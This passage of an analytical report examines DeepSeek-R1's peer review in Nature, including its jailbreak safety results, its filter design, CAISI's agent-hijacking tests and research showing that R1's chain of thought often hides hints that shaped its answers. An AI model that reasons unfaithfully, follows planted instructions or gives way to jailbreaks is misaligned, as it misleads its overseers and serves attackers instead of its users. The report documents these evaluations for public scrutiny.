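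In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the much wider accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had distilled American models on an industrial scale. As Stan (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed the American models that each company had allegedly targeted and dated the conduct from late 2024. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date as 2024 at the latest. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the accusation covers the last months of its development but also more than a year and a half of later work, and is not evidence about R1 in particular.

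At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, before the advisory came out, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models.

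Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The same US official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The successful replications of R1 support the second view, at least for its mathematical reasoning.

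### The model's humanlike voice

R1's chain of thought reads like a person thinking aloud, partly by design. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person altogether, while R1 writes "I" more often because it was trained on the rewritten cold-start examples. DeepSeek says it wanted this style mainly to make the product more engaging.

In the supplement, DeepSeek acknowledges that the vivid reasoning style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It adds that the style mostly reflects patterns DeepSeek engineered and is not a sign that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence. This concession is striking because DeepSeek's main claim is that its model developed reasoning strategies by itself. The two statements are compatible if the concession applies to R1 and the claim to R1-Zero, but a reader could easily miss the distinction.

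DeepSeek still kept its best-known humanlike example, the "aha moment". Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote "wait" three times, mentioned an aha moment and started again from the original equation. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek called this an aha moment for the researchers too, and a sign of "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". R1-Zero was never trained on the conversational rewriting, so that can't explain the phrase. But Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base already wrote such things before any RL, so the phrase probably came from human writing in the pretraining data, which makes it weak evidence of a sudden insight.

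Kambhampati objects to reading the chain of thought as a record of how the model reaches its answer. He points out that the reward depends only on the result, so if R1-Zero follows two dead ends and then finds the right solution, training reinforces the dead ends too. DeepSeek found that R1 wrote under 7,000 tokens of reasoning on easy competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest, and interpreted this as the model thinking longer when it needed to. Kambhampati accepts that the extra text can help the model but doubts that it corresponds to the steps of a solution. He worries that people who see a correct answer after a page of plausible reasoning will assume the model followed the right process.

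The American AI company Anthropic tested this in 2025 by inserting hints about the answer into questions. When a hint influenced R1's answer, its chain of thought acknowledged the hint only 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported a rate of 74.8%, but it used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

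## What did publication in Nature do for outside scrutiny of frontier models?

Publication in *Nature* gave outsiders a detailed safety report on R1, along with the referees' questions and DeepSeek's replies. It came eight months after the model's release and did not let anyone check the training runs. The safety report's most useful finding is that, without DeepSeek's external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86% of harmful questions when the researchers combined them with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to ignore its safety training.

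### The case for journal review

Scientific American reported that R1 was thought to be the first major large language model to go through peer review. AI companies usually publish their own technical reports, and outsiders can't require them to add missing details. An editorial published with the paper in *Nature*, "Bring us your LLMs", argued that peer review makes such work clearer and restrains hype in an industry whose claims are often hard to verify. R1's referees pressed DeepSeek for more information about its safety tests and how it kept test questions out of the training data.

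Tunstall, one of the referees, said that it is very hard to evaluate whether companies' systems are dangerous unless they share much of their process publicly. If a company reports that its model handles 95% of harmful requests safely, for example, readers need to know who wrote the requests, who graded the answers, and whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the request. DeepSeek's safety report covers all of this, and the filter makes a very large difference to R1's results.

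DeepSeek submitted the manuscript on 14 February 2025, and it went through several rounds of comments, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). *Nature* publishes referee reports automatically only for manuscripts submitted since 16 June 2025, as the scholarly publishing body UKSG notes in *Transparent peer review to be extended to all of Nature’s research papers* (2025). Authors who submitted earlier had to opt in, so DeepSeek presumably chose to publish its exchange with the referees.

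### R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek's own service checks conversations with a risk-control system that is separate from the model. The system compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety rules and uses V3's assessment to decide whether to retract the exchange. People who download R1's weights don't get this protection unless they build something similar, which DeepSeek advises developers to do.

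The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a safety test with 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm. The researchers translated the questions into English, bringing the total to 1,120. A version of GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or a refusal, and on a sample its labels agreed with human judgements more than 95% of the time. The researchers then repeated the test with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232.

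| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions (%) | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks (%) | Refusals, jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |

In the paper's ethics statement, the DeepSeek team rates R1's safety as moderate on its own, comparable with GPT-4o of May 2024, and as superior with the risk-control system on. The comparison with GPT-4o is fair for direct questions. It also holds across 50 languages, where R1 alone got a safety score of 74.2% and GPT-4o got 75.2%. But under jailbreaks, R1 alone gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. The main text warns that jailbreaks can work on R1, but the rates are only in the supplement.

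The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use, so the gap with GPT-4o may partly reflect OpenAI's filters. The comparison with V3 avoids this problem because DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base and tested both without a filter. Jailbreaks roughly doubled V3's rate of unsafe answers and more than tripled R1's. DeepSeek did not isolate the cause, but something in R1's later training probably made it easier to manipulate, even though the final stage rewarded safe answers with a reward model trained on 106,000 labelled examples.

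The filter also raised R1's refusal rate on direct questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. This is a drawback because DeepSeek would rather the model gave a safe answer with a warning than refused.

R1's visible reasoning may be another weakness. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, R1 alone scored 35.0% for safety, compared with 72.7% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek links the low score to intellectual property, since R1 will write out copyrighted song lyrics on request. But the score rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the chain of thought, which suggests that R1 often put unsafe material in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

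Some mistakes remained after review. DeepSeek writes that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. With the filter, 6.6% of its answers to these questions were unsafe, but without it 28.9% were, the worst rate of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek also says jailbreaks made every model refuse more often, but R1 alone refused less often. Readers can catch both errors because DeepSeek published the numbers.

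In the ethics statement, DeepSeek names two dangers that it did not test for in the safety report. First, better reasoning could make a harmful plan more workable. DeepSeek measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, but not how much those answers would help someone carry out an attack. Second, anyone can train a public model further and weaken its protections. DeepSeek reports no tests on a version of R1 altered in this way.

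### The US government's test

On 30 September 2025, thirteen days after the paper appeared, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

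Comparing DeepSeek's 86% with CAISI's 94% can't show whether the update made R1 less safe, because the two teams used different questions and jailbreaks. The American models CAISI tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were also newer than the ones DeepSeek had tested.

CAISI had an interest in the result. It did the work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the result as evidence that "American AI dominates". A sceptical reader could suspect that CAISI had picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. But political bias is unlikely to explain the main finding about jailbreaks, because DeepSeek had just published a similarly high figure itself, despite having reason to want a low one.

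CAISI also tested the models as agents, using software that let them carry out tasks such as sending emails. The testers planted malicious instructions to divert the agents from their users' tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the US frontier models. DeepSeek's safety report has no comparable test, which is understandable because DeepSeek describes the January model as unable to use tools. So the referees reviewed evidence about a chatbot while developers were starting to build agents on its successors.

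### What the referees could not check

DeepSeek released R1's weights, the code for running it and samples of its data, but not the training code or the full training data. The referees could therefore examine the finished model, but for much of the paper they could only judge whether DeepSeek's account was complete and consistent.

At least one part of it isn't. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions each, which is 332,800 questions if repeats count. The *Nature* paper gives this as 1.6 epochs, or passes through the training set. The set should therefore contain

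332,800 ÷ 1.6 = 208,000 questions

DeepSeek's data table lists 80,000 reasoning questions, or 88,000 if that total doesn't already include the bug-fixing problems. If the set had 80,000 questions, R1-Zero would have gone through it about 4.2 times. Even if R1-Zero had also trained on the table's 66,000 general requests, that wouldn't close the gap.

Neither the paper's methods section nor the supplement's data section reconciles the figures, and the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* repeats the 1.6 epochs. The table may describe only R1's data, because the methods section points to the supplement for data when describing R1's first RL stage. R1-Zero could have had a larger set, in which case DeepSeek has not published a breakdown of the questions used in its central experiment. If the table does cover R1-Zero, the number of epochs is wrong. Neither possibility casts much doubt on the rise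 in AIME scores, but a laboratory trying to repeat the run would need to know which is true.

The timing was a bigger limitation, because DeepSeek submitted the paper 25 days after releasing the weights. The referees had no chance to delay the release or ask for changes to the model. By publication day, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can still act on a late finding, for instance by adding a filter. DeepSeek could do that for its own service but not for the copies on other people's computers. Journal review at this pace can't serve as a safety check before release, though it can improve the public record.

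*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, the critique in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, also faults DeepSeek for counting its training examples in detail without explaining where they came from, how it had collected them or whether they raised copyright problems. This is mostly right, though the supplement names some sources, including 5,151 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. Another objection is that the safety tests are static, whereas real attackers adapt. DeepSeek's large collection of jailbreaks only partly answers this, since a fixed collection can't respond to a model's defences. The critique recommends standard documentation for datasets, ethics review by people from several disciplines and independent audits.

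Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) graded DeepSeek's openness in its December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek earned points on four of the first fifteen indicators, which concern data. It got credit for explaining how and why it generated synthetic data, and for describing the general methods and purposes of its data processing. It earned no points on the indicators for naming its main public datasets, web crawler or licensed sources, or for describing the pay and conditions of the people who produced data for it.

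Peer review improved DeepSeek's rating on data only slightly. The *Nature* supplement contributed to one of the four points by clarifying which models had generated the synthetic data. It also states that the base model was trained on web pages and e-books, but Stanford CRFM gave no point for this because DeepSeek didn't specify whether it had crawled them itself or used existing datasets.

### Scrutiny without a journal

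The best reply to these complaints is that other researchers could try the method themselves. Kambhampati, who also reviewed the paper, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so others could verify and improve its algorithms. Open-Reasoner-Zero reproduced the growth in answer length. Yue and colleagues, who doubted that the training produced new abilities, still found that GRPO made a model much more accurate on its first attempt.

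These experiments support the method, but they don't verify R1-Zero's own training run, because they used much smaller models and different data. Publication in *Nature* also contributed little to them, because both came out earlier, when researchers were working from the preprint and the released models. Sun said at the time of publication that almost all of that year's work on RL for language models might have taken some inspiration from R1.

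Open weights also allow much faster outside testing than a journal can offer. Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American models.

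CAISI tested V4 on both public and private benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, NIST reports that V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench may be harder, since the score of OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini dropped by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so the wider gap doesn't prove that V4 had seen the public questions. But referees who saw only public benchmarks would have thought V4 and GPT-5.5 were much closer than they were on CAISI's test.

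It is unclear whether DeepSeek has submitted V4 to a journal, or whether any other developer has put a frontier model through journal review since R1.

Companies can also allow outside scrutiny by showing evaluators their internal data. A prominent example came in November 2026 from METR, an independent evaluator that spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment. But Anthropic could redact non-public information, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other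 developers. Readers must therefore take more on trust than readers of the R1 paper, who can at least test the model, but METR could check the company's claims against private evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
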